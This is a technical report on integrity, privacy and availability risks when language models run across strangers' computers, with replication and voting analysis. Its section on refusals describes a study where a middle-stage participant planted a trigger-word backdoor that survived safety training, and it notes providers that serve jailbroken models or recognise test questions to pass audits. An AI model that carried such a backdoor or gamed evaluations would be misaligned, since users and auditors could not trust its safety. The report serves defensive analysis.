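# Judging the safety of language models run across strangers' computers

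## How a volunteer swarm runs a language model

A volunteer swarm is a set of independently owned computers that together run one large language model over the internet. Each computer holds part of the model on its graphics card (GPU), and a user's request passes from one machine to the next until every part of the model has processed it. The approach borrows from volunteer-computing projects such as SETI@home, which spread scientific calculations over home computers. It became possible for language models once developers began to publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run. Petals, a research system from 2022, ran models with more than 100 billion parameters this way, and in 2026 several projects use the same principle and let anyone add a machine. Users of these swarms seldom know who owns the machines that handle their requests.

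### Tokens, layers and the attention cache

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed dictionary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each token in the dictionary is to come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

*DESERVE* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run using Llama 3, an open-weights model from Meta, as its example. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of transformer layers then reworks the list one layer at a time, which takes most of the computing time. The lists that pass between layers are called activations. An output layer converts the final list into probabilities. In a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020, 175 billion parameters), the list for one token has 12,288 entries after every layer. One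 machine can therefore stop after any layer and send the list to another machine to continue.

Each transformer layer also combines the current token with the earlier ones, an operation called attention. This requires two further lists, keys and values, for every earlier token. These lists do not change once the layer has computed them, so the machine stores them in an attention cache (usually called a "KV cache" in the literature) instead of recomputing them at every step. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) puts the cache for a GPT-3-sized model at 9.6 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.7 MB per token.

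*PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two phases of generation prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, fills the cache and produces the first new token. During decoding, it produces one token per pass and reads the cache each time.

### Cutting the model by layers

BLOOM, an open-weights model that the BigScience research project released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 352 GB, while a gaming card typically has between 8 and 24 GB of memory. Llama 3 70B is less than half BLOOM's size but still needs about 130 GB, which Wu and colleagues equate to two H100 data-centre cards or eight RTX 4090 gaming cards. Newer models can also be too large for one gaming card. Mesh LLM's *GLM 5.1 UD Q3 K S layers*, a package that prepares a 2026 model for use across several machines, contains 79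 layer files totalling 334.7 GB, even after heavy compression of the weights.

An owner with a single graphics card can keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them onto the card a few layers at a time, a method called offloading. Generating each token then requires moving the entire model onto the card. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *PETALS* that this would take BLOOM at least 5.5 seconds per token from the fastest ordinary memory and 22 seconds from a solid-state drive.

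Splitting the model among machines avoids that traffic, and there are two common ways to do it. Tensor parallelism gives every machine a slice of each layer, so the machines must exchange partial results within every layer, many times per token. This is rarely practical outside a data centre. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a stage, which is a group of consecutive layers. Only the activations at the boundary between two stages cross the network, so volunteer systems that span the internet use this method.

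Even so, the network can take up most of the time when the machines are far apart. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Petals on three machines, each holding 20 layers of a LLaMA-30B model. They tested the machines first in a data centre and then spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Each stage sent 416 KB per step for a batch of 32 requests in both tests, but network time rose from 10 to 58 milliseconds, and its share of the total rose from 18 to 57 per cent.

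Borzunov and colleagues calculated that BLOOM needs 44 servers by dividing its 352 GB of 16-bit weights by 8 GB, the memory of the smallest card they allowed for. Storing the weights in 8 bits halves that to 22 without visibly reducing accuracy. BLOOM averaged 70.1 per cent on three standard benchmarks with 16-bit weights and 70.3 with 8-bit weights. Both server counts are lower bounds because servers hold whole layers. BLOOM has 70 layers of nearly 5 GB each in 16 bits, so an 8 GB card can hold only one. With 8-bit weights it can hold three, which leaves little memory for the attention cache.

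### One token's path through Petals

Petals has two roles, client and server. A client is the user's program, which starts a request and receives the result. A server is a volunteer's computer that holds some of the model's layers and runs them for clients. A volunteer can set up a server by typing two commands, according to Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023), an introduction for general readers.

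Before generating text, the client needs a chain, a sequence of servers that together hold all the model's layers. Each server lists its layers and computing speed in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store jointly without a central operator. The client searches for the chain with the lowest total time, using the network delays it measures to nearby servers and the computing speeds those servers report.

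After the prompt has gone through the chain and the client has picked a new token, the client looks up the token's embedding in a table it stores locally. For BLOOM, this table has 3.6 billion parameters, so the client needs 12 GB of memory but no graphics card. The client then sends the embedding, a list of numbers, to the first server. At GPT-3's size, the list takes 24 KiB (12,288 numbers of two bytes each), about 1/200 of the space the same token takes up in the attention caches. Because the activations are so much smaller, the swarm sends them between machines and leaves the caches in place.

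The first server runs its layers in order. At each layer it reads the keys and values of the earlier tokens from its cache, computes the layer's output and adds the new token's entries to the cache. It then passes its final activations to the next server, which does the same with its own layers. The last server sends its output back to the client, which computes the probabilities, picks the next token and begins again. The servers handle only numbers, but both Petals papers warn that those holding the first layers can recover the user's text from what they receive.

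In the simplest version of the protocol, all of this traffic runs through the client. The deployed version is faster because each server sends its output to the next server and to the client at the same time. In both versions, the client gets a copy of the activations at every boundary between stages.

Speed depends mostly on network delay. In a test with 14 servers in Europe and North America, BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens per second, against a theoretical best of 0.18 for offloading. When Borzunov and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B on three older cards, cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 megabits per second left the rate at 2.29 tokens per second, but raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds lowered it to 1.57. A chain with fewer, larger stages is therefore faster, and it also relies on fewer strangers' computers.

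### Recovering from a crash

A server can disappear in the middle of an answer because volunteers switch their machines off. Its part of the attention cache is then lost, and no other server can continue without those keys and values. Starting again from the first token works for short texts, but a text of 1,024 tokens on four stages requires about 4,000 hand-offs. If one in a thousand fails, a run that restarts after every failure rarely reaches the end.

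Petals solves this by having the client store every input sent to each stage. When a call to a server fails, the client bans that server, finds one or more replacements that hold the missing layers, and sends them the stored inputs. The replacements run their layers on these inputs to rebuild the lost cache. The other servers keep their caches, and generation resumes at the token where it stopped.

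Borzunov and colleagues tested the procedure on a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, with four stages and artificial failures. The figures below are generation steps per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Share of hand-offs that fail | Restart from the beginning | Recompute all earlier tokens at every step | Petals recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
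| 1 in 100 | not finished within an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

The procedure is somewhat slower when nothing fails, which the paper attributes to less mature code, but much faster when failures are common.

None of this protects against a dishonest server, one that departs from the agreed computation for gain or to do harm. Recovery starts only when a call fails. A server that skips half its layers, or runs a model that needs less compute, still returns a list of the right length on time, so the client accepts it and stores it as the input to the next stage. If the next server later crashes, its replacement will rebuild the cache from these false values even though it is working correctly.

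Petals includes checksums, short values computed from the activations, which let the client and the next server confirm that they received the same list. A match rules out a server that sends one list to the client and another down the chain, but it doesn't show that the list is correct. The 2023 paper promises inference "with the same correctness guarantees as when running locally", which holds only if every server in the chain is honest. An appendix to the paper acknowledges that servers may return wrong outputs out of malice or to collect rewards without doing the work, and proposes test requests as a future remedy.

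### Why two honest servers can disagree

One way to check a server's work is to run the same stage on a second server and compare the numbers. The comparison can't require an exact match, because rounding can make the results differ slightly even when both servers are honest. This variation is called nondeterminism.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits, so the order in which a machine adds numbers can change the total. The common 16-bit format keeps 11 binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even whole numbers. If a machine adds 2,048 + 1 + 1 from left to right, the first step gives 2,049, which the standard rule rounds to 2,048. The second 1 is rounded away in the same way, and the total is 2,048. If the machine adds the two ones first, it then adds 2 to 2,048 and gets the exact answer, 2,050. Formats with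 more digits have the same problem, but their rounding errors are smaller.

Each entry in a list of activations is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics card divides this sum among many small processors and then adds up their partial results. How it divides the sum, and therefore the order of addition, depends on the model of card and often on how many requests the card is handling together (the batch). Lin and Zhang (2026) therefore warn in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that two honest runs may differ when the hardware or the batch differs. Such differences are common in volunteer swarms. For example, the 14 servers in the Petals test used five kinds of card.

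The discrepancies are usually in the last digits and don't change which token is chosen. Occasionally, though, two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, and a tiny difference changes which one is picked. The two runs then continue from different texts and may have little in common a paragraph later, so comparing finished answers can make an honest server look dishonest. Comparing activations for identical inputs is safer because the discrepancy stays small, but someone must decide how much to tolerate, and a dishonest server can avoid detection by keeping its deviations within that margin. Petals avoids one other source of disagreement by having the client make any random choice of token, so two honest servers with the same inputs should agree up to rounding.

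### Which systems run this way in 2026

It is unclear how active Petals still is. The project was still inviting volunteers to serve Llama 3.1 405B in October 2024, according to a copy of its project page from that month. SwarmLLM, a newer competitor, lists Petals' last release as September 2023. Volunteers may still be running servers despite the old release, but a prospective user would have to check that those servers cover every layer of the model they want.

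SwarmLLM is active, though its developers still label it alpha software. According to the project's own account from September 2026, new installations automatically join a public swarm, and a model too large for any one member runs on a chain of several. The largest chain the project reports ran a 14-billion-parameter model on three machines on two continents. That model is small compared with BLOOM.

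Mesh LLM also has a public network that anyone can join. If one machine can hold the whole model, that machine runs all of it. Otherwise, the software spreads the layers over several machines, excluding any with a round-trip delay above 80 milliseconds. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a split in which one machine runs layers 0 to 15 and sends its activations to the next, which runs layers 16 to 31.

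Two features of Mesh LLM make it harder to tell what a user has received. The first concerns mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, or "experts", only a few of which process any given token. According to the project's documentation, Mesh LLM distributes these models differently, giving each machine a shared core and a subset of the experts. Each machine then answers alone, and because it lacks the other experts, its output may differ from the full model's. Second, the software can query other models when the first one is uncertain, and the user sees a single answer with no sign of this.

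Tong and colleagues designed Parallax, from the company Gradient, to improve on Petals, where each client and server makes its own choices without an overall plan. Parallax first places the layers of several copies of the model across the available cards, keeping each copy within one region and using as few stages as possible. It then picks the fastest chain for each request. In tests on volunteer machines, it delivered on average 1.58 times the throughput of earlier decentralized systems. According to the instructions for the released software, Gradient's *Parallax*, a user starts a scheduler and other machines join with its address, so whoever runs the cluster can decide whom to invite. The model is split across machines as in a public swarm, but the owner may know every participant.

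Standards work has also begun. In March, the IETF (2026) posted an Internet-Draft that outlines a framework for inference among participants who do not trust one another. The framework is a proposal, not a running service.

Many other networks of volunteer machines do not split models, though their names can suggest otherwise. Fortytwo advertises "swarm inference", but each node runs its own small model, and the nodes then rank one another's answers. In the peer-to-peer design in *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (Nair and Saini, 2026), every worker runs the full model, and the network only decides which worker gets each request. Nair and Saini assume that workers may crash but never cheat. BeeNet, the early network that Lin and Zhang describe, starts with jobs whose models fit on a single consumer graphics card, and its design accounts for cheating.

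A worker that runs a whole model receives text and returns text, so a checker can repeat the job from the prompt and trace a wrong answer to that machine. When the model is split across a chain of servers, a wrong answer could come from any of them (22 in the BLOOM example), and a checker can't tell which one from the finished text.

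## Stating what must be assured, and against whom

A check that catches a server running the wrong weights does not stop a server from keeping a copy of the prompt. A prospective user therefore has to decide which failures matter and who might cause them before choosing how to check a swarm.

### Five separate assurances

The question of whether a swarm is safe combines five assurances, and different people can break each one.

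| Assurance | Meaning | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The output is what the named model produces from the given input | Any server in the chain |
| Attribution | Someone can show which server caused a wrong result | A server owner who denies a wrong result, or a user who accuses an honest server |
| Confidentiality | Nobody but the user learns the prompt | Any server that receives activations, even one that computes correctly |
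| Availability | The swarm returns an answer within a reasonable time | Owners who switch off or slow down their servers |
| Limits on harmful use | The swarm does not help anyone do serious harm | The user |

Integrity means that the swarm runs the computation correctly, not that its answer is true. If BLOOM gives a wrong date when it runs correctly, a swarm that returns the same wrong date has integrity. The user also has to specify which computation counts as correct. In Borzunov and colleagues' tests of BLOOM, Petals servers stored the weights in 8 bits and compressed the activations they exchanged, which halved the traffic without noticeably affecting the text. If the user chose the uncompressed 16-bit model as the reference, all these honest servers would count as deviating from it.

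Each assurance can hold while another fails. An honest-but-curious server, for example, computes correctly but tries to learn the user's data. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that passes on the right activations, keeps a copy of what it received and later reconstructs the prompt from it. The user gets a correct answer, so checking the output would not reveal the loss of privacy. A server that returns made-up numbers and records nothing breaks integrity but leaves the prompt private.

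When integrity fails and a user receives a wrong result, the user can still have attribution, meaning proof of who produced it. In DeServe, Wu and colleagues' system, machine owners put down a deposit and sign the results they return. A user who receives a wrong result can take the signed copy to arbitration and claim the deposit.

Availability can fail even when every server is honest. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 servers that joined and left on a daily cycle. When each server held a random run of BLOOM's layers, the swarm produced nothing most of the time because some layers had no server. Petals avoids this by moving servers to the layers with the least capacity. A dishonest server that answers quickly doesn't reduce availability.

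The first four assurances protect the user, while limits on harmful use protect other people from the user. A chain of honest servers will process a harmful request as faithfully as a harmless one. Strong confidentiality can make limits harder to enforce, because a safety filter on a server can check very little if the server cannot read the prompt.

### What a dishonest server can change

Some dishonest servers try to avoid work. Wu and colleagues describe a crude case in which a contributor claims to use a graphics card but runs the software on a cheap ordinary processor and returns dummy values in the right format. If a whole stage in a chain returned dummy values, the text would probably become nonsense, and the user would notice.

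Other shortcuts skip part of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the savings from three of them on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Substituting a slightly smaller model saved 21 per cent of the computation, skipping every other layer saved 38 per cent, and pruning the weights to a more compact approximation saved 43 per cent.

A server can also store its layers at a lower precision than promised. With 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights, the same card could hold about twice as many layers and earn more in a network that pays by the layer. *VeriLLM* (2025) warns that the resulting errors may be small at each position but accumulate over a long text. The harm to the user may still be small, judging by BLOOM's benchmark scores at 8 bits.

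A company that hosts a whole model can replace it with any other. A server in a chain is more constrained because it must pass activations to the next server in the named model's format, but it can still run altered weights for its own layers.

Other dishonest server owners want to change the answers. Their servers may do all the promised work, or more, but use altered weights or change the activations before sending them on. Qu and colleagues list this manipulation of the text, along with deliberate delay, among the threats to systems like Petals. Penalties that only cancel out the gain from saved computing time may not deter these owners. Lin and Zhang acknowledge a similar gap in their analysis, which counts only saved computation as the gain from cheating. A worker who can also resell prompts has more to gain than their model includes.

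Either kind of server may cheat selectively. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) focuses on providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which saves money while leaving most answers unchanged. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) also considers a provider that recognizes published test questions and uses the genuine model only for those.

### How one altered stage affects the whole answer

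If the fifth server in a chain changes its output for a single token, the sixth server computes its keys and values from the altered output and stores them in its attention cache. Every later server does the same, even though each performs its own computation correctly. The client then receives altered activations from the last server and computes different probabilities for the next token.

The effect continues even if the fifth server behaves honestly from then on, because the later servers keep reading the altered keys and values from their caches until the answer ends. If the alteration has led the client to pick a different token, that token goes back through the whole chain, so even the first four servers, which never received an altered activation, are now processing a different text.

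Some changes, such as the rounding differences between honest servers, have no visible effect. But a large change can corrupt everything computed after it, and *SENTINEL* (2026) describes similar cascading failures when servers sabotage activations during training.

### Why refusals depend on every stage

Training a model to refuse harmful requests adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so there is no separate refusal component for a client to check. A user can therefore infer little about a swarm's safety from a published test of the model unless every stage runs the weights that the testers used. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) includes jailbroken and maliciously fine-tuned copies among the models that a provider might secretly serve.

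*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) shows how much damage a dishonest participant can do by controlling one stage of a model, though during training rather than inference. The researchers split a model among several machines for further training and gave the dishonest participant a middle stage, where it saw neither the prompts nor the generated text. Gensyn, the company behind the work, gives results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model split into four stages in its summary, *Backdoor in the Middle*. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94 per cent of prompts that contained a secret trigger word, and otherwise behaved like a model from an honest run. After another round of safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60 per cent of unsafe prompts.

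The participant's changes during training become part of the finished model, which doesn't happen when a server only answers requests, so the percentages don't measure what a dishonest server could do to a single answer. They are still evidence that the owner of a middle stage can do harm without seeing any text.

### Evidence that commercial providers deviate

Most of the evidence on how often providers serve something other than the model they name comes from companies that host whole models. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) at nine companies in the summer of 2024, all serving Meta's Llama models. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of prompts many times, ran the same prompts on Meta's published weights, and tested statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. To avoid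 penalizing an ordinary choice of precision, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, although only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect the output. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper declares this interest and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

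Bruckner's census from July 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random number, and compared how often each answer came up. These frequencies are stable for a given model, so they serve as a fingerprint. Bruckner could compare two providers of the same model in 34 cases, and in 10 of them the fingerprints differed as much as those of different models.

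Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, mostly closed ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they checked failed a fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Harmfulness scores also varied, from slightly below the official model's to nearly double. A user who relied on the official model's safety record could have been badly misled.

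A mismatch doesn't prove that a provider cheated. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of the operator's intent. Honest providers also differ in how they run a model. *API-TAIL* lists 36 endpoints for two open-weights models. Ten of them served weights in roughly 4-bit precision, added their own instructions to the prompt or ignored the user's temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. Some had documented these choices. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that providers of the same model also differ in speed, error handling and the length of text they accept. An endpoint that runs the right weights still can't process a document longer than its limit.

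Allowing for honest variation makes cheating harder to detect. With 200 requests, *API-TAIL*'s method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a cheaper or older model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but never in one setting.

These audits show that undisclosed changes are common even among companies with customers and reputations to lose. None of the audits covered a volunteer swarm, so they don't show how many volunteers would cheat.

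### Cheating among volunteers

SETI@home, a volunteer project whose participants analysed radio signals rather than running language models, had signed up three million users by 2001. Biersdorfer (2001), in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, reported that fewer than 1 per cent of work units appeared to have been tampered with. Even so, David Anderson, the project's coordinator, estimated that in some months half of its resources went into catching cheats.

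The project paid nothing, and the cheats seemed to want only a higher place in its public rankings. Commercial projects were beginning to offer money for similar work, and Armin Lenz, a former executive at one such company, expected any incentive to invite cheating. Petals could face the same problem if it adopted the reward points that Borzunov and colleagues suggest for attracting more servers.

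### The chance of a clean chain

Even a small share of dishonest servers matters when every answer depends on many servers. Suppose each server is dishonest with probability *f*, independently of the others. A chain of *k* servers is clean, meaning it contains no dishonest server, with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The table applies this to four ways of running BLOOM. Borzunov and colleagues tested the chains of 3 and 10 servers, and the lengths of the longer chains are the minimum numbers of 8 GB cards they calculated.

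| Servers in the chain | Clean chains if *f* = 1% | Clean chains if *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (80 GB data-centre cards) | 97% | 86% |
| 10 (24 GB gaming cards) | 90% | 60% |
| 22 (8 GB cards, 8-bit weights) | 80% | 32% |
| 44 (8 GB cards, 16-bit weights) | 64% | 10% |

For all the servers in a chain of 22 to be honest 99 per cent of the time, no more than about one server in 2,200 could be dishonest. Crashes raise the risk because each replacement is another stranger's computer. If five of the 22 servers drop out during an answer and five others take over, the answer depends on 27 servers. At *f* = 5%, the chance that all 27 are honest is 25 per cent.

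A chain with a dishonest server can still return a correct answer, because the server may cheat only occasionally. If 5 per cent of servers are dishonest and each cheats on a random tenth of its requests, about 90 per cent of answers from a chain of 22 servers will be free of tampering. The other 10 per cent may still include the answer to a user's important request.

The values of 1 and 5 per cent are illustrations, not estimates. SETI@home's figure is the closest available, but it counts tampered work rather than dishonest volunteers. A swarm that pays its servers might also attract more cheats.

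### One owner with many identities

The formula also relies on servers being independent. Sybil identities, which are many network identities that one party controls, break that assumption. If joining a swarm requires no money or effort, one owner can appear as hundreds of unrelated volunteers, so the number of servers is a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

In April 2024, the paid network io.net, which rents out graphics cards, reported a Sybil attack. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said people seeking rewards had tried to connect about 1.8 million fake cards, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The network had recently reported more than half a million nodes, but Shadid said the company had verified only 120,000 in tests, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric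 hoping for airdrop*. Shadid's figures were part of the company's response to critics who doubted its capacity.

Which stages an owner's servers run can matter more than how many servers it has. Suppose a swarm has 22 stages with the same number of servers for each, and one owner runs all the servers for a single stage. No chain is clean, because every chain has to pass through that stage. The owner has only about 4.5 per cent of the swarm, so the formula would wrongly predict that 36 per cent of chains are clean. Petals servers choose which layers to hold, and clients prefer fast, nearby servers, so an owner's place in the model and its share of the traffic need not be random.

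One owner's servers may also cluster in the same chains. They then affect fewer answers than the formula predicts, but each affected chain contains several servers that can cooperate. Qu and colleagues note that recovering a prompt is easier when one attacker controls several servers, because the attacker has more information. Common ownership also weakens checks that rely on independent opinions, such as a vote among servers that repeat the same work. Lin and Zhang assume that the auditors in their network don't collude with the workers they check, an assumption that fails if one person runs both.

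Banning a dishonest server achieves little if its owner can return under another name, as banned SETI@home users could. AI Horde, a volunteer network that generates images and text, limits how many machines, or "workers", a newcomer can add. After a "raid" on its language-model side, its operators limited untrusted users to three workers, capped the number at each internet address and barred untrusted language-model workers from connecting through a VPN, according to dbzer0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*. An honest volunteer with four machines therefore has to earn the operators' trust before connecting the fourth.

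## Repeating the work on other servers and comparing

A client can catch a wrong result by giving the same work to other servers and comparing the answers, without knowing anything about the server that produced it. The number of servers needed depends on how badly a faulty one can behave and on who compares the answers.

### How many copies a vote needs

A machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different machines. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), which compares the machines to generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, even though some are traitors. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) includes collusion between faulty machines in the definition. The paper also describes a milder failure, fail-stop, in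 which a machine halts and the others can detect that it has. Petals' crash recovery deals with servers that stop, whereas a dishonest server has a Byzantine fault.

Let *m* be the largest number of faulty machines that a system must tolerate. (Many papers call this number *f*, but this report uses *f* for the probability that a server is dishonest.) If machines can only fail by stopping, *m* + 1 replicas (copies of the service) are enough, because at least one keeps running and any answer that arrives is correct.

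Byzantine faults require more machines, especially when the machines have to agree. Suppose a commander sends an order to lieutenants A and B, and one of the three is a traitor. A hears "attack" from the commander, but B reports hearing "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and A cannot tell which. A must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal B must follow whatever order B received. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

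With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. Lamport and colleagues extended the argument to larger groups by having each of three generals simulate a third of the group. They concluded that agreement despite *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals, even if the agreement is only approximate.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit, because the lieutenants can show each other the two contradictory orders. But the proof assumes a general can tell when a message is missing, and on the internet a silent machine may just be slow. The system in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* by Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) still needs 3*m* + 1 machines to agree on the order in which to process requests, even when it uses signatures.

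Carrying out the requests takes only 2*m* + 1 machines. Even if *m* of them return the same false answer, the other *m* + 1 return the correct one and outvote them. A client can accept an answer as soon as *m* + 1 replies match, since at least one of them must come from an honest machine. A client therefore needs three machines to tolerate one dishonest one, because with two it could see that the answers differ but not which one is false.

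A swarm client needs only 2*m* + 1 replicas because it sends the same input to each one, compares the replies itself and doesn't have to prove the result to anyone else. The answer also doesn't depend on other users' requests, so the servers don't need to agree on an order for processing them. This changes if the swarm keeps a shared record of bans or rewards without a central operator, because the servers must then agree on its contents. Users who send requests through a gateway, an operator that forwards them to the swarm, must also trust the gateway to compare the replies honestly.

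### How volunteer science projects compare results

Most volunteer science projects, including SETI@home, have used BOINC, an open-source system that distributes jobs to volunteers' computers. David Anderson, SETI@home's coordinator, led its development from 2002. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes a standard check that runs each job on two unrelated computers. If the outputs agree, the project accepts them. If not, it sends the job to a third computer, and keeps sending out copies until enough results match (a quorum) or the number of copies reaches a limit. Projects can require a larger quorum, and a strict majority of the finished copies must then agree.

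Honest computers can return different results in volunteer science too, because their processors and mathematical libraries round differently. For calculations in which small errors stay small, a project can supply a program that accepts two results if they match within a set tolerance. Many physical simulations magnify small errors, so for these BOINC offers homogeneous redundancy, which sorts computers into classes that should produce identical results and sends every copy of a job to the same class. The coarser of its two built-in schemes sorts by operating system and processor manufacturer, and the finer one also sorts by processor model.

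Running every job twice at least halves a project's capacity. BOINC reduces the repeated work with adaptive replication, which counts how many of a computer's results in a row have passed the comparison. Once the count passes a threshold, the project repeats only some of that computer's jobs, and the share falls towards zero as the count grows. Anderson reports that this keeps the rate of accepted errors low even with malicious volunteers, while jobs run little more than once on average.

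This would be harder to do in a swarm. A BOINC project has a central server that assigns the jobs and stores every computer's track record. In Petals, each client chooses its own servers, and a client that uses a server once a month would take years to build up a useful count. A BOINC project can also allow weeks for a result and send out another copy of the job if it doesn't arrive, while someone chatting with a language model expects the next word within about a second.

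### Voting on whole chains or on single stages

Borzunov and colleagues suggest that Petals clients could send their data through several chains with no servers in common and compare the outputs. In the earlier example, BLOOM runs on 22 stages and each server independently has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, so a single chain is clean with probability *p* = 32 per cent. The probability that at least two of three chains are clean is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is only 25 per cent.

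The vote does worse than a single chain because a majority helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If 5 per cent of servers are dishonest, a chain of more than 13 servers is more likely to be wrong. The comparison can still reveal a problem. In another 44 per cent of cases exactly one chain is clean, and if the other two return different false results, the client sees three different answers. The client then knows that something is wrong, but not which answer is correct or which of the 66 servers are responsible.

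The client could instead apply the vote to each stage. It would send the same activations to three servers, keep the result that at least two of them return, and send that to three servers for the next stage. Petals does not do this, but its client already receives the output of every stage. The client can also ask a server to run only some of the layers it holds, so three servers whose layers overlap could run the same stage.

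A stage then fails only if at least two of its three servers are dishonest, which has a probability of 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³, or 0.725 per cent. The probability that all 22 stages have an honest majority is 0.99275²², or about 85 per cent. Both arrangements use 66 servers, about three of them dishonest on average. Two dishonest servers in different chains can spoil two of the three whole-chain answers, but they can outvote the honest server at a stage only if they both serve that stage.

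The table gives the probabilities for other chain lengths, again with 5 per cent of servers dishonest.

| Stages | One chain is clean | At least two of three chains are clean | Honest majority at every stage, three servers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 65% | 93% |
| 22 | 32% | 25% | 85% |
| 44 | 10% | 3% | 73% |

With five servers per stage, the chance of being safe with 22 stages rises to 97 per cent. These chances hold even if every dishonest server cheats on this request and those at the same stage return the same false numbers. If they return different numbers, no two replies match, and the client can ask more servers.

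Comparing results at each stage also stops an error before later servers build on it. According to *SENTINEL*, traditional Byzantine-tolerant training methods, which assume that each machine holds the whole model, do not address errors that spread from one server to the next.

### The cost in computing and delay

Three replicas take three times the computation and three times the memory for attention caches. For a GPT-3-sized model and a text of 2,048 tokens, the caches grow from 9.6 GB to about 29 GB across the swarm.

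BOINC's rule of using a third machine only when the first two disagree would take less computation. If 5 per cent of servers are dishonest, two servers at a stage are both honest about 90 per cent of the time, so the average falls to about 2.1 copies per stage. The protection stays the same, because two matching replies already decide a vote of three. However, a third server that joins in the middle of an answer must first rebuild the attention cache, as a server replacing a crashed one does.

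The client can run whole chains side by side, so it mainly waits for the slower of two matching chains. Voting at every stage adds more delay because the activations have to return to the client each time. On a chain of 22 servers that pass activations directly to one another, each token requires 23 one-way trips across the network, compared with 44 when there is a vote at every stage. If a trip takes 50 milliseconds, the network time for a 300-token answer rises from just under 6 minutes to 11. The extra servers may also be slower than the ones the client would have chosen first.

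Many swarms would have too few machines for either arrangement. Borzunov and colleagues tested BLOOM on 14 real servers, and in their simulation of a daily cycle, the number of active servers fell to between 15 and 25 at the quietest times. Even with only ten servers per chain, three disjoint chains would need 30.

### Honest servers that do not match

Voting assumes that honest machines return the same output for the same input, but rounding can make their outputs differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by running four models under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always choosing the most probable token so that chance played no part. For one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model run in a common 16-bit format, accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across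 the 12 set-ups, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens.

In one case, two runs diverged at a word where the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. The second run gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

Calculating in 32 bits eliminated the variation on the mathematics problems for that model, but some variation remained on some other tests. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. This makes rounding errors smaller, but not identical across different cards. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared LayerCast's matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia data-centre card. At least one card produced different bits from the others in each of the seven test cases.

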